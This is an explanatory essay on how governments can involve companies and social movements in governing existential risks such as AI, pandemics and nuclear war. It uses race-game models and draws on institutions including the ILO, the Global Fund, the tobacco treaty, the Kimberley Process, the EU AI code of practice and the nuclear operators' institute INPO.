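# Bringing companies and social movements into the governance of existential risk

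## Why governments cannot govern existential risk alone

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm worldwide, whether or not recovery is possible. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, define a global catastrophe as the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population. In practice the two categories overlap. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could stop at catastrophe or go further, and preventing either outcome would take much the same work.

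Governments make and enforce laws, alone or together through treaties and international organisations. Companies own or operate much of the dangerous technology. A social movement is a sustained effort by many people and groups, mostly outside public office, to change policy or conduct. Companies and movements are both non-state actors, meaning organised participants that are not governments. Scholars of global governance often write "civil society" or "NGOs" (non-governmental organisations) where a campaigner would say "movement", and they usually include unions, charities and expert bodies.

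Only governments can imprison people or order a laboratory to close. That power is of little use to a government that does not know what the laboratory is doing or does not want to find out. For several of the worst hazards, at least some of the knowledge and motivation to act comes from outside government.

### Who controls the hazard, who knows about it, who can compel

Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models, because few can afford the electricity and computing power required. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) names OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek; Google is another. These developers also know the most about the hazard. They hold models internally before release, so the public may not see everything a company can do, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this gap in its model of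 AI competition. A government can compel a developer on its own territory, but much of what it learns about an unreleased model comes from the company or from an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests the company's products or inspects its safety practices. The evaluator usually needs the company's permission to do this.

In biology, control is more scattered. Universities, hospitals, state laboratories and companies all handle dangerous organisms. Private firms also make genes to order, and many screen those orders voluntarily. FJehn describes a 2020 model by Sandberg and Nelson in which an attacker must conceive a method, build and test it, evade capture and then scale it up. Weak actors are numerous but tend to fail at one of these steps, so most of the present risk comes from well-resourced institutions. The same equipment serves peaceful and hostile work, so laboratory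 workers are best placed to know which kind is being done. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention bans the weapons, but according to Rhodes and Kemp it has no verification regime and a support unit of three staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspecting organisation with around 500 staff and a yearly budget of about €70 million. National governments can compel their own laboratories to comply with the ban on biological weapons, but no international body routinely checks that they do.

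In the case of nuclear weapons, the state itself owns the hazard. The United States and Russia hold almost 90 per cent of all warheads, according to FJehn, and seven other countries hold the rest. Twenty-eight companies maintain and produce the American arsenal as contractors. The US president alone can order a strike, without the consent of the four main advisers. The nuclear-weapon states know about the danger, but no higher authority can compel them to act. Rhodes and Kemp saw no indication that these states would make significant moves towards disarmament in the coming decades. Outsiders have been able to apply pressure. Rhodes and Kemp considered the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a civil-society coalition, pivotal in bringing about the 2017 treaty that prohibits the weapons.

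### The map of catastrophic-risk governance

Rhodes and Kemp made their map in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation. It covers eight hazards: AI, asteroids, pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare, climate change, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), nuclear war, super-volcanic eruptions, and unknown risks. It also includes inequality and ecological collapse, two drivers that make any catastrophe more likely or worse. For each, they examined all the institutions working on the problem, including those outside government, and looked for gaps in their coverage.

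The most extensive bodies of law cover nuclear weapons, climate, and disease and biological or chemical weapons, but they are not necessarily effective. The climate treaties target average warming and contain no mechanism for responding rapidly to an approaching tipping point, and the Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels. The nearest thing to a ban on solar geoengineering is a non-binding 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States, a likely developer of the technology, has not joined. Super-volcanic eruptions happen roughly once in 17,000 years, far more often than globally catastrophic asteroid impacts, yet governments give asteroids more attention. Ozone governance has succeeded, which Rhodes and Kemp credit largely to enforcement and to trade restrictions on countries that stay out. No central body has the power to coordinate responses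 across all these risks or to foresee new ones.

They found that no international law directly governed the development of AI with roughly human-level general ability. Expert groups and self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes and applies to its own members, had filled the gap. A 2017 survey they cite found 45 projects trying to build such AI, 15 of which were directly involved in safety research. This is the most dated part of their account, since governments have now passed AI laws, including the European Union's AI Act. Their general conclusion has held up better. In December 2025 the Global Challenges Foundation published a new report, which the Planetary Security Initiative (2026), in *Global Challenges Foundation's (GCF) Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026*, summarises as finding the governance architecture "increasingly inadequate" to modern existential threats.

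Rhodes and Kemp offer limited guidance on involving companies and movements. They argue against excluding companies from the governance of catastrophic risk, but warn that it may be necessary to moderate their influence. Their concern is close to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. They leave open whether more non-state activity goes with more effective governance. Non-state actors could easily be most active where state governance is weak. Volcanologists, for example, dominate the governance of volcanoes because states have mostly stayed away. Rhodes and Kemp's five recommendations cover instruments that address several risks at once, research on what drives those risks, treaties that step up action at early warning signs, coordination between regimes, and foresight at the United Nations, but none explains how to bring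 companies or campaigns into governance.

### The governance triangle and orchestration

The literature on regulating multinational business is more useful here. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) places several dozen regulatory schemes on a triangle with states, companies and NGOs at its corners. The larger an actor's share in running a scheme, the closer the scheme sits to that actor's corner. A scheme can involve one, two or all three kinds of actor, which gives seven possible combinations.

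| Who runs the scheme | Example | Began |
|---|---|---|
| States | Germany's Blue Angel eco-label | 1978 |
| Companies | Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme | 1987 |
| NGOs | Sullivan Principles on company conduct | 1977 |
| States and companies | Equator Principles for banks | 2003 |
| States and NGOs | Principles for Responsible Investment | 2006 |
| Companies and NGOs | Forest Stewardship Council | 1993 |
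| All three | Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds | 2003 |

Before 1985, states ran nearly all the schemes. Companies and NGOs then wrote more codes of their own, and later set up joint schemes. States, companies and NGOs still ran few schemes together. Most of the newer schemes rely on voluntary public commitments. No law requires companies to make them, but customers and campaigners can make them hard to refuse. Abbott and Snidal use "NGO" broadly, to include investors, unions and student groups.

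They criticize states for leaving these schemes largely to themselves. They argue that the schemes lack orchestration, in which a government or international body steers private actors through support and recognition instead of command. In directive orchestration, the orchestrator attaches binding conditions to something the private actor wants, as the International Finance Corporation does when it requires its borrowers to meet environmental and social safeguards. In facilitative orchestration, it convenes, funds or endorses private actors. The US Department of Labor did this in the 1990s when it brought the apparel industry and its critics together in a partnership on working conditions.

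*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes orchestration from delegation. A government that delegates gives an agent authority, pays it, monitors it and can take the authority back. An orchestrator cannot control its partner in these ways, so it looks for one that already shares its goal. The World Health Organization (WHO) used orchestration for disease reporting. Some member states wanted to keep the sole right to announce outbreaks on their territory. The WHO built up new networks that spread outbreak information anyway, and the states ratified the networks after they had proved useful against the respiratory disease SARS.

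The method has two weaknesses that matter here. First, willing partners may be incapable. Foreign donors in post-war Kosovo found multi-ethnic groups eager to work for reconciliation, but both sides of the conflict despised those groups for being multi-ethnic. Second, support can make a partner strong enough to leave. European governments helped their banks grow into national champions, many of which later lobbied to move their supervision from the national to the European level. Abbott and Snidal expect the approach, in many areas, only to soften the failures of international regulation. Their cases also come from labour, human rights and the environment, where a scheme that fails can start again, while an existential risk may not allow a second attempt.

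### Two companies, two games

Whether support and recognition can be enough depends on what each participant gains by cheating. A simple example is a game in which two companies each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If A expects B to hold back, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If A expects B to race, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races in either case. B reasons the same way, so both score 1 when both could have scored 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a company sure that its rival will hold back does best as a free rider, gaining from the other's restraint without restraining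 itself.

Now suppose a government imposes a fine F on any company that races, and a racing company actually pays it with probability q. The expected cost of racing is qF. Racing now yields 4 − qF against a restrained rival, compared with 3 for restraint, and 1 − qF against a racing rival, compared with 0. In both cases restraint is the better choice once qF exceeds 1. If the government catches one racer in four (q = 0.25), F must exceed 4, more than the full payoff from racing against a restrained rival. If it catches one in twenty, F must exceed 20.

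Governments supply the fine, F, but they are often badly placed to supply the probability of detection, q, which depends on engineers, scientists, auditors and rivals who can see what the company is doing. A very large fine cannot fully make up for poor detection, since a company cannot pay more than it owns. The fine also has to be imposed for racing itself, because after a disaster there may be nobody left to collect it.

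Suppose there is no fine, but a company that races alone gets 2 instead of 4. The payoff might be lower because racing alone frightens off customers and staff, or because the company believes a disaster would ruin it too. If B restrains, A now prefers restraint, 3 against 2. If B races, A still prefers racing, 1 against 0. Both companies restraining and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A restrains when p is above one half.

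The first version is an enforcement problem, and the second is an assurance problem. A fine of 2 with a one-in-four chance of being paid changes nothing in the first version, because the expected fine, qF, is only 0.5. In the second version, the same fine lowers the level of trust A needs from one half to one quarter. Inspection is useful in both versions, because it makes punishment possible in the first and lets an honest company prove its honesty in the second.

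Researchers disagree about whether the race to build advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem. Abbott and Snidal treat business regulation in general as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race between states to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is an assurance problem, which they call a trust dilemma, because the race is so dangerous even to the winner. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), find that either description can apply. In their model of two states, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends on how heavily each state weighs that catastrophe against a rival's victory. When the states are nearly level in the race and weigh catastrophe lightly, racing is the only stable result. When they weigh it more heavily, both prefer a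 joint pause but fear that the other will cheat.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division for companies, a case that is more immediate now that several heads of AI labs have called for a slower pace. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once capability exceeds safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In equilibria that depend only on the firms' current positions, the firms always race when the danger is low, may either race or hold back when it is moderate, and cannot keep racing forever when it is high. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

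All these payoffs reflect beliefs about danger, which differ between companies. If company A has the first version's payoffs and company B has the second's, A will race whatever B does, and B, seeing this, will race too. One company that thinks disaster is unlikely is therefore enough to make a rival race, even if the rival disagrees. It seems safer, then, to plan for enforcement and to treat assurance as an arrangement that may hold until enforcement is in place.

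### The order of the work

The first task is to decide who takes part, since one absent or unconvinced rival can undermine the others' restraint. The rivals must then agree on what restraint means and come to expect it of each other. An agreement between competitors to go slower can break competition law (antitrust law in the United States), so they need to settle whether it is lawful before anybody signs. The promises must be worded so that an outsider can test whether they are being kept. Otherwise, q is close to zero however many inspectors there are.

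Checking comes next, and raises q. Organised public pressure can directly lower the lone racer's payoff by depriving it of customers, staff or permits, and it can give a reluctant government a reason to impose F. Contracts, treaties and statutes come last, because they turn a practice that people have already tried into an obligation with a penalty for breaking it. Real efforts will not follow this order strictly. Public pressure in particular may have to start early, since companies with the first version's payoffs have little reason to negotiate without it.

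## Deciding who takes part and with what power

Organisers use the word "multi-stakeholder" for arrangements as different as a public comment form and a board on which companies can block decisions. Anyone who wants to include companies and movements has to decide which ones take part and what each may do.

### Five grades of participation

A body that consults outsiders asks for their views and then decides without them. Observers may attend meetings, read the papers and sometimes speak. Expert advisers help write the evidence or the draft that others will decide on. Voting members take part in the decision, and a member with a veto can block it alone. These roles run roughly from least to most power, but an engineer who writes the first draft of a safety rule may shape it more than a delegate with one vote in a hundred.

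| Grade | Expertise gained | Speed | Legitimacy | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted | Whatever outsiders choose to send | Weeks or months | Weak, since nobody has to act on the replies | Low on paper, though rich groups send more |
| Observing | Little, as information mostly flows outwards | Almost no delay | Better, because outsiders can report what they saw | Moderate, through lobbying in the corridors |
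| Advising as an expert | High | Months for each report | Depends on who chose the experts and who pays them | High if the experts work for the regulated firms |
| Voting | High, because members want to persuade each other | Often years | Strong among groups with seats | High, but other members can outvote the industry |
| Veto | High | Slowest, and may stop altogether | Strong with the holder, poor with everybody it blocks | Highest |

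Legitimacy here means that people accept a decision as rightly made, even if they dislike it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between judging AI rules by the procedure that produced them and judging them by their results. Giving an affected group a seat improves the procedure but may not improve the results, and could make them worse if the seat goes to somebody who wants the rule to fail.

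Giving every group the same right to take part also tends to leave some with more influence than others. Chan, Boran and colleagues warn in *Promises and risks of nonstate action in climate and sustainability governance* that powerful private actors can set standards that suit their own economic interests, while small organisations in poorer countries may lack the staff to take part at all. Organisations from the global North led most of the voluntary climate actions registered with the UN. The article is an opinion piece about climate and development, but the problem is likely to be worse in AI, where a few companies can assign a full-time team to a consultation that a charity has to answer in its spare time.

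An actor can hold a veto even if the rules don't explicitly grant one. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, any bloc with more than a third can stop it, and if it needs consensus, any member can. A company with no seat on any decision-making body can also hold a veto in practice if inspectors need its permission to examine a model.

### The International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, has given employers and workers a vote for more than a century. Under the ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the yearly conference. They vote individually, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government. Adopting a new convention, a treaty that member states may then ratify, requires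 two-thirds of the votes cast.

The ILO has 187 member states. If every delegate attended and voted yes or no, there would be 748 votes, of which governments would hold 374 and employers and workers 187 each. A convention would need 499 votes to pass, so even if all governments agreed, they would be 125 short. Employers could not block it alone either, because that would take 250 votes. Even if they all voted together, they would need another 63, about as many as 32 governments hold.

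Governments nominate the employers' and workers' delegates, but three rules make it harder for them to send their friends. The government must choose people in agreement with the organisations most representative of employers or workers in the country. The conference can refuse a delegate's credentials by a two-thirds vote. If a government nominates only one of the two delegates, that delegate may speak but not vote, so a government that leaves out the workers' delegate also deprives the employers' delegate of a vote.

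The ILO gives other outsiders less power. Technical experts can join committees without a vote, delegates' advisers normally speak only on request, and the organisation may consult international NGOs. A Governing Body of 56 sets the conference agenda. Under the ILO's rules, 28 of its members represent governments, 14 represent employers and 14 represent workers. The employers' and workers' delegates elect their own representatives. Ten of the government seats belong permanently to states "of chief industrial importance", including Brazil, China and Germany, according to the International Organisation of Employers' *What is the ILO Governing Body?*.

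Both groups also help enforce conventions. A union or employers' association can report that a state is failing to observe a convention it has ratified, and the Governing Body can publish the report if the government gives no satisfactory answer. A conference delegate's complaint can lead to a commission of inquiry. This gives people who see violations at work a formal way to raise them, which helps with the problem of detection in the racing game described in the previous section.

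In June 2026 the conference used this system to adopt Convention 193, on work arranged through digital platforms. The convention covers taxi and delivery drivers, and online workers who label data and moderate content. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Workers gain the right to a written explanation of automated decisions that seriously harm them, such as suspension, and to a review involving a human. Some protections, including the right to organise and to safe conditions, apply whether or not national law treats the worker as an employee.

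Employers' representatives had argued for looser rules, but the final text drew only eight votes against, so very few of them can have opposed it. They had some reason to accept it. Before the conference it was unclear whether the convention would presume that platform workers are employees, and *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026), from the employment lawyers' network Ius Laboris, notes that the final text does not. States need only take "appropriate measures" to classify workers correctly, guided mainly by the facts of the work. The United States Council for International Business called it "a great achievement" that countries could keep their existing classification laws, in a statement that RIPESS (2026), a network of cooperatives and solidarity-economy groups, quotes disapprovingly. Since most governments wanted stronger protections, the employers' votes and seats in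 the negotiation probably softened the text, and may also have helped it win its large majority.

The convention took more than eight years of campaigning by transport unions and the wider labour movement, according to the ITF's *Historic victory for platform workers*. The Governing Body put the subject on the agenda in 2023, and the conference negotiated in 2025 and again in 2026. Even so, delegates ran out of time for the recommendation, a non-binding guide to putting the convention into practice. The convention binds states that ratify it, starting a year after ratification, but does not bind platforms directly. The United States, home of several of the largest platforms, voted against it.

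Groups outside the two recognised sides, employers and workers, had to work through others. Human Rights Watch gave input throughout the drafting but had no vote. Cooperatives have no obvious place in an organisation built around employers and workers, because their members are both. RIPESS asked the conference to recognise worker-owned platforms explicitly, and now wants the unfinished recommendation to do so.

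### The Global Fund board

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria raises money and gives it to health programmes, mostly in poorer countries. Of its 28 board members, 20 can vote. The bylaws of the Global Fund (2022) give eight votes to donors, seven to developing countries and five to civil society and the private sector. Those five go to a company representative, a private foundation, an NGO from a developed country, an NGO from a developing country, and an NGO representative who lives with HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. The WHO, the UN's AIDS programme and the World Bank sit on the board without votes, as do the chair, the vice-chair and the executive director.

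The Global Fund's board tries to reach consensus first. If it fails, any voting member can call a vote, which takes place in two blocs of ten. The company and the foundation vote with the eight donor governments, and the two NGOs and the affected community vote with the seven developing countries. A motion needs two-thirds of those present in each bloc. When everyone is present, that means seven votes in each, so any four members of one bloc can block a motion. The three civil-society members therefore need one developing country to join them to block a motion, while the company and the foundation need two donor governments. The procedures for the board's February 2026 meeting also applied this double majority to choosing the executive director.

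This design lets the patients' representative influence decisions without first persuading most of the board. It also stops donors from deciding matters alone on the strength of their money. Each constituency chooses its own representative, subject to any minimum standards the board may set. An independent panel of experts reviews funding applications before the board decides on them. Because this panel is separate from the members who vote, the company member has less chance to pass off an interest as technical advice.

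Seats still only partly reflect geography and money. The African Constituencies, the two groups through which 46 African countries share two votes, point out that Africa receives more than 70 per cent of the Global Fund's money, and have asked for more seats. A large donor with a vote can also still reduce its contributions. In *54th Global Fund Board meeting* (2026), Aidspan, which monitors the fund, described the board at its February 2026 meeting as under pressure from shrinking aid and the influence of the United States, with a risk that community programmes would suffer.

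Governments and NGOs want to stay in the Global Fund because it gives out money. A body restraining dangerous technology would lack that advantage. A frontier developer has less reason to join a board that can only slow it down, and would need some other incentive, such as market access or protection from a less careful rival.

### The Committee on World Food Security

The Committee on World Food Security, a UN body based in Rome, gives movements less formal power than the Global Fund but more control over who represents them. Governments reformed it in 2009, after a jump in food prices had pushed many people into hunger. Civil society, companies, foundations, research bodies and UN agencies are "participants", with more rights than observers usually have. They may speak in the debates, help prepare the agenda and documents, and put forward proposals, but only states make the decisions.

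The reform invited civil-society groups to organise their own participation. They set up a mechanism with 11 constituencies, including small farmers, fishing communities, pastoralists, Indigenous peoples, farm workers, the landless, women and young people. NGOs are just one constituency, so a professional charity in London cannot easily speak for herders in Kenya. Governments do not pick the mechanism's coordinators. The original design had 41 of them: four for small farmers, two for each of the other ten constituencies, and one for each of 17 sub-regions.

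Companies have a separate mechanism. On the advisory group that works with the committee's elected officers, civil society originally had four seats and business associations had one. The reasoning was that hungry people and small producers had the most at stake and the fewest other ways to reach a minister. Business groups have complained about this ratio.

The committee's best-known product is a set of voluntary guidelines on rights to land, fisheries and forests, which it endorsed in 2012 after negotiations that included civil society and companies. It is hard to know whether governments would have granted such broad speaking rights if the guidelines had been binding.

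### Keeping an industry out

By contrast, Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, obliges governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests" of the industry. Governments had evidence that the rule was needed. Lawsuits in the United States had forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, and in 2000 a committee of experts used them to show how the companies had worked for years to undermine the WHO's tobacco programme.

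In 2008 the treaty's members adopted guidelines that start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and public health. Under these guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. They should refuse partnerships and voluntary codes offered in place of law, and keep industry employees off the bodies that make tobacco policy and off delegations to the treaty's meetings. The same applies to state-owned tobacco companies.

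The case for excluding tobacco companies rests on two facts. Cigarettes kill people who use them exactly as intended, so a company cannot make its main product safe and keep selling as much of it. Public-health researchers can also measure the harm without the manufacturer's help. Where both are true of an industry, giving it a seat adds risk and very little knowledge.

Neither is as clearly true of AI. A developer can at least in principle sell a safer model, and its staff would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. The developer also holds much of the evidence about its unreleased models. Some campaigners would answer that a company racing to build superintelligence is in the same position as a tobacco company, because no safe version of its product exists yet. If they are right about the danger, the conflict of interest is just as deep, but those governing AI would still need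 evidence that the company holds.

The tobacco guidelines offer a partial model, in which governments exclude the companies from policymaking but still require them to hand over accurate information about their products and activities. A regulator could treat frontier developers the same way, requiring them to disclose information and answer questions but giving them no seat on the committee that sets the limits. The ozone treaty gave industry a larger role by putting its engineers on the expert panels, where they helped judge which chemicals users could replace.

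### Influence without a vote, and a seat without power

American oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, as governments began to discuss a climate treaty. It attended the negotiations as an observer, with no more formal rights than an environmental group. Its members concentrated instead on lobbying in Washington, advertising against the Kyoto Protocol and attacking the scientific assessments on which the talks relied. In 1996 the coalition accused a lead author of the UN climate panel's second report of improperly altering a chapter to play down uncertainty. The scientists involved replied that they had made the changes in response to review comments, as the process required.

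The coalition's own technical committee contradicted its publicity in a 1995 draft for members. The committee wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied", and it found the sceptics' alternative theories unconvincing. Court documents later showed that the coalition cut the passage on those theories before circulating the paper.

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries alone or would seriously harm the American economy. President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. According to State Department notes for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition that year, the coalition's members had some influence on his decision. Nobody can say how much the coalition mattered compared with unions, farm groups and public worry about petrol prices. BP, Shell and Ford had left the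 coalition by 2001, and it closed in 2002.

Industry's limited right to take part in the climate convention did little to contain its influence. The convention's members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and an industry without a vote can still block a decision if it wins over one important government. Designers who worry about capture tend to look at who gets a seat, but they should also look at lobbying of national governments and at who writes and reviews the science.

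The Kimberley Process failed in a different way. Governments launched it in 2003 to keep diamonds that finance rebel armies out of the legal trade. Abbott and Snidal put it in the middle of their governance triangle, among the schemes that states, companies and NGOs run together. Formally, though, only governments make decisions, and they do so by consensus. The diamond industry and a coalition of NGOs are observers, but they sit in working groups and join review visits.

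Global Witness, a campaigning organisation whose investigations had helped to create the scheme, left in December 2011. The immediate cause was the member states' decision the month before to let exports resume from Zimbabwe's Marange diamond fields. Soldiers had taken over the fields in 2008 and, by campaigners' count, killed around 200 people. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as stones that fund rebels against legitimate governments, so it did not cover violence by a government's own army. Global Witness also complained that governments had failed to deal with smuggling from Côte d'Ivoire and rule-breaking by Venezuela.

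Because the scheme decided by consensus, Zimbabwe and its allies could veto any wider definition. The NGOs had no vote, so they could only stay and add to the scheme's credibility, or leave and lose access to the meetings and inspections. Global Witness left, other groups stayed for the inspections, and the scheme continued without widening the definition. An NGO should probably ask at the beginning for exit terms that cover what would make it leave, whether it may publish what it learned, and whether the scheme must then stop claiming civil-society support.

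### How AI governance has handed out the seats

The European Union's AI Act gives different groups different levels of participation. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety. A code of practice explains how they can meet these duties. Under Article 56, the EU's AI Office may invite the developers and national authorities "to participate" in drawing up the code, while civil society, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process".

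Nearly 1,000 people and organisations registered when drafting of the code began in September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, ran four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment and a final version in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. On the scale above, almost all participants were consulted, the chairs were experts with unusual power, and the European Commission and the member states kept the final say over approving the code.

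Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the largest companies privileged access and weakened the text, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and crowded online meetings. Authors' and publishers' organisations disliked the copyright chapter for similar reasons. The Commission had good reason to question the developers, who would have to carry out the measures and knew which were technically possible, but that does not explain why critics could not hear the answers, at least where no trade secret was involved.

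Companies had more power at the end, because signing was voluntary. By August 2025, when the duties took effect, about two dozen had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Each developer could therefore decide whether the code applied to it, but those that do not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do so. This arrangement seems sensible, provided that the AI Office enforces the Act against them.

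In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, list the resolution among the UN's steps towards a worldwide framework. Companies can also take part by contributing to research such as this study, whose contributors come from universities and from firms including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Lenovo.

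The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. Companies, unions and campaigns hold no seats, but people who work for them can apply. The panel summarises evidence and may not prescribe policy. The General Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States.

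The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments and other "stakeholders" discuss the subject, and the two co-chairs, both from governments, summarise what they heard. Social movements can speak, but the discussion doesn't end in a vote that they could win. Neither the Dialogue nor the UN's scientific panel on AI covers military AI.

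Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined the AI work of the UN, the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe and several series of summits up to mid-2025. States set the agenda, negotiated the commitments, controlled how they were carried out and decided which other actors to admit. Companies and civil society mostly took part at the consultation stage.

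More than 2,000 delegates attended the first summit on military AI, in The Hague, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint statement before they arrived. When the Council of Europe wrote its AI convention, experts, companies and NGOs took part in the early work. The states then closed the most sensitive stage to them at the request of the United States, which did not want its position made public. During talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact, stakeholder consultations were held separately from the negotiation and consisted of updates and exchanges of views. China has gone further, proposing that countries be the only actors in international cooperation on AI.

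Natorski studied formal authority in bodies that states had set up, so it is not very surprising that states held the most. The chapter leaves open how far companies, experts and campaigners influence what governments want before meetings begin, and the example of the Global Climate Coalition suggests that their influence could be large. The finding is still useful to a movement with a small budget, because in most of these bodies a year spent on winning better speaking rights may achieve less than persuading one government that already has a vote.

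### Questions for choosing a grade

A participant that knows a lot that nobody else can find out needs at least an expert's role or a legal duty to disclose, but not necessarily a vote. Frontier developers know the most about their own models, and they also gain the most from a loose limit. A fair starting point would be to require them to supply evidence, let them challenge technical errors in public, and exclude them from the final vote on thresholds.

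A participant has a practical veto, whatever the rules provide, if the arrangement could not work without it. A pause among five developers, for example, may collapse if the fourth-largest walks out. It is better to recognise such a veto early and limit it. The Global Fund's voting rule is an attractive way to do this, because four objectors can block a decision but one cannot. For an emergency measure, such as halting a dangerous training run, a threshold of four may still make blocking too easy. The designer might instead let a small expert group order a short stop that the full membership can later overturn.

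How fast the hazard develops also matters. Eight years of campaigning for a convention was slow for delivery riders and would be far too slow for an AI model that a company plans to release next spring. Slow bodies can set the general duties, but a smaller body with a narrower mandate has to update the tests.

Participants differ in how much influence they have outside the formal process. A large company that is denied a vote can still call a minister, which a patients' group or village cooperative often cannot do. This is an argument for giving the weaker participant more formal power, and for paying for the travel, translation and technical advice without which it may not take part. It is also a reason to publish records of meetings between officials and companies, since critics already suspect that AI companies asking for regulation want rules that suit themselves.

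Deciding who speaks for a movement is the hardest question, because many movements have no members, no elections and no agreed leader. A union can show how many people pay dues, but a campaign against superintelligence may have 200,000 names on an email list, a staff of 12 and three donors. If the campaign gets one vote on a board, it is unclear whether that vote represents the people on the list, the staff or the donors.

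Existing institutions use different tests to decide who takes part. The ILO looks for the most representative organisation, which works where people join organisations. The food-security committee lets affected groups choose their own delegates and gives extra weight to those with most at stake. The Global Fund reserves a seat for somebody who has lived with one of the diseases it targets. All three tests depend on a recognisable group of people, but an existential risk threatens everyone, including people not yet born, so no campaign can show that the people at risk chose it to represent them.

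One option is to give a movement group a place as an observer or expert because of the work it does, without treating it as a representative of the people it claims to speak for. That work could include finding violations, bringing in whistleblowers or explaining decisions to the public, and the group can lose its place if it stops. It should publish who funds it and how it chose its delegate. If the public needs a vote on how much risk to accept, a randomly selected panel of citizens would have a better claim to cast it than any campaign, though so far governments have mostly used such panels for advice. Rival movements should also have access, including those who think the danger is exaggerated. An organiser who admits only agreeable campaigners will learn of the others' objections later, when they protest from outside.

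## Getting rival companies to restrain themselves together

Companies that face public anger often offer to write and apply their own rules. The American nuclear and chemical industries both did so after disasters five years apart, with very different results. Nuclear operators inspected each other, and those that did badly lost money and standing, while chemical companies mostly accepted each other's assurances without checking them.

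### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed on the lesson. Although little radiation escaped, the accident damaged the prospects of every nuclear utility in the country, including the careful ones. Before the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which all of them joined.

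Joseph Rees, who studies regulation, tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes the owners' position after the accident. A second meltdown anywhere might have closed all their plants, so each owner depended on the competence of the worst operator. Most of them had the payoffs of the assurance version of the racing game, meaning they were willing to spend on safety if they were confident that the others were spending too.

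INPO's inspections gave them that confidence. Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people visits each plant for around two weeks. Some work for INPO, and others are operators and engineers on loan from other utilities, who take ideas back to their own companies. The team watches people at work in the control room and on repairs, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and discusses the problems with the plant's managers and the chief executive. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It also sends incident reports to all its members, so operators in Pennsylvania can learn about a stuck valve in Ohio.

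INPO shows its ratings to the utilities' chief executives but not to the public. At a yearly conference, INPO's president showed them how every plant had scored, by name. An executive with a poor score had to sit among peers whose plants he was endangering, and some of them would telephone him afterwards. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires INPO membership and charges highly rated plants less.

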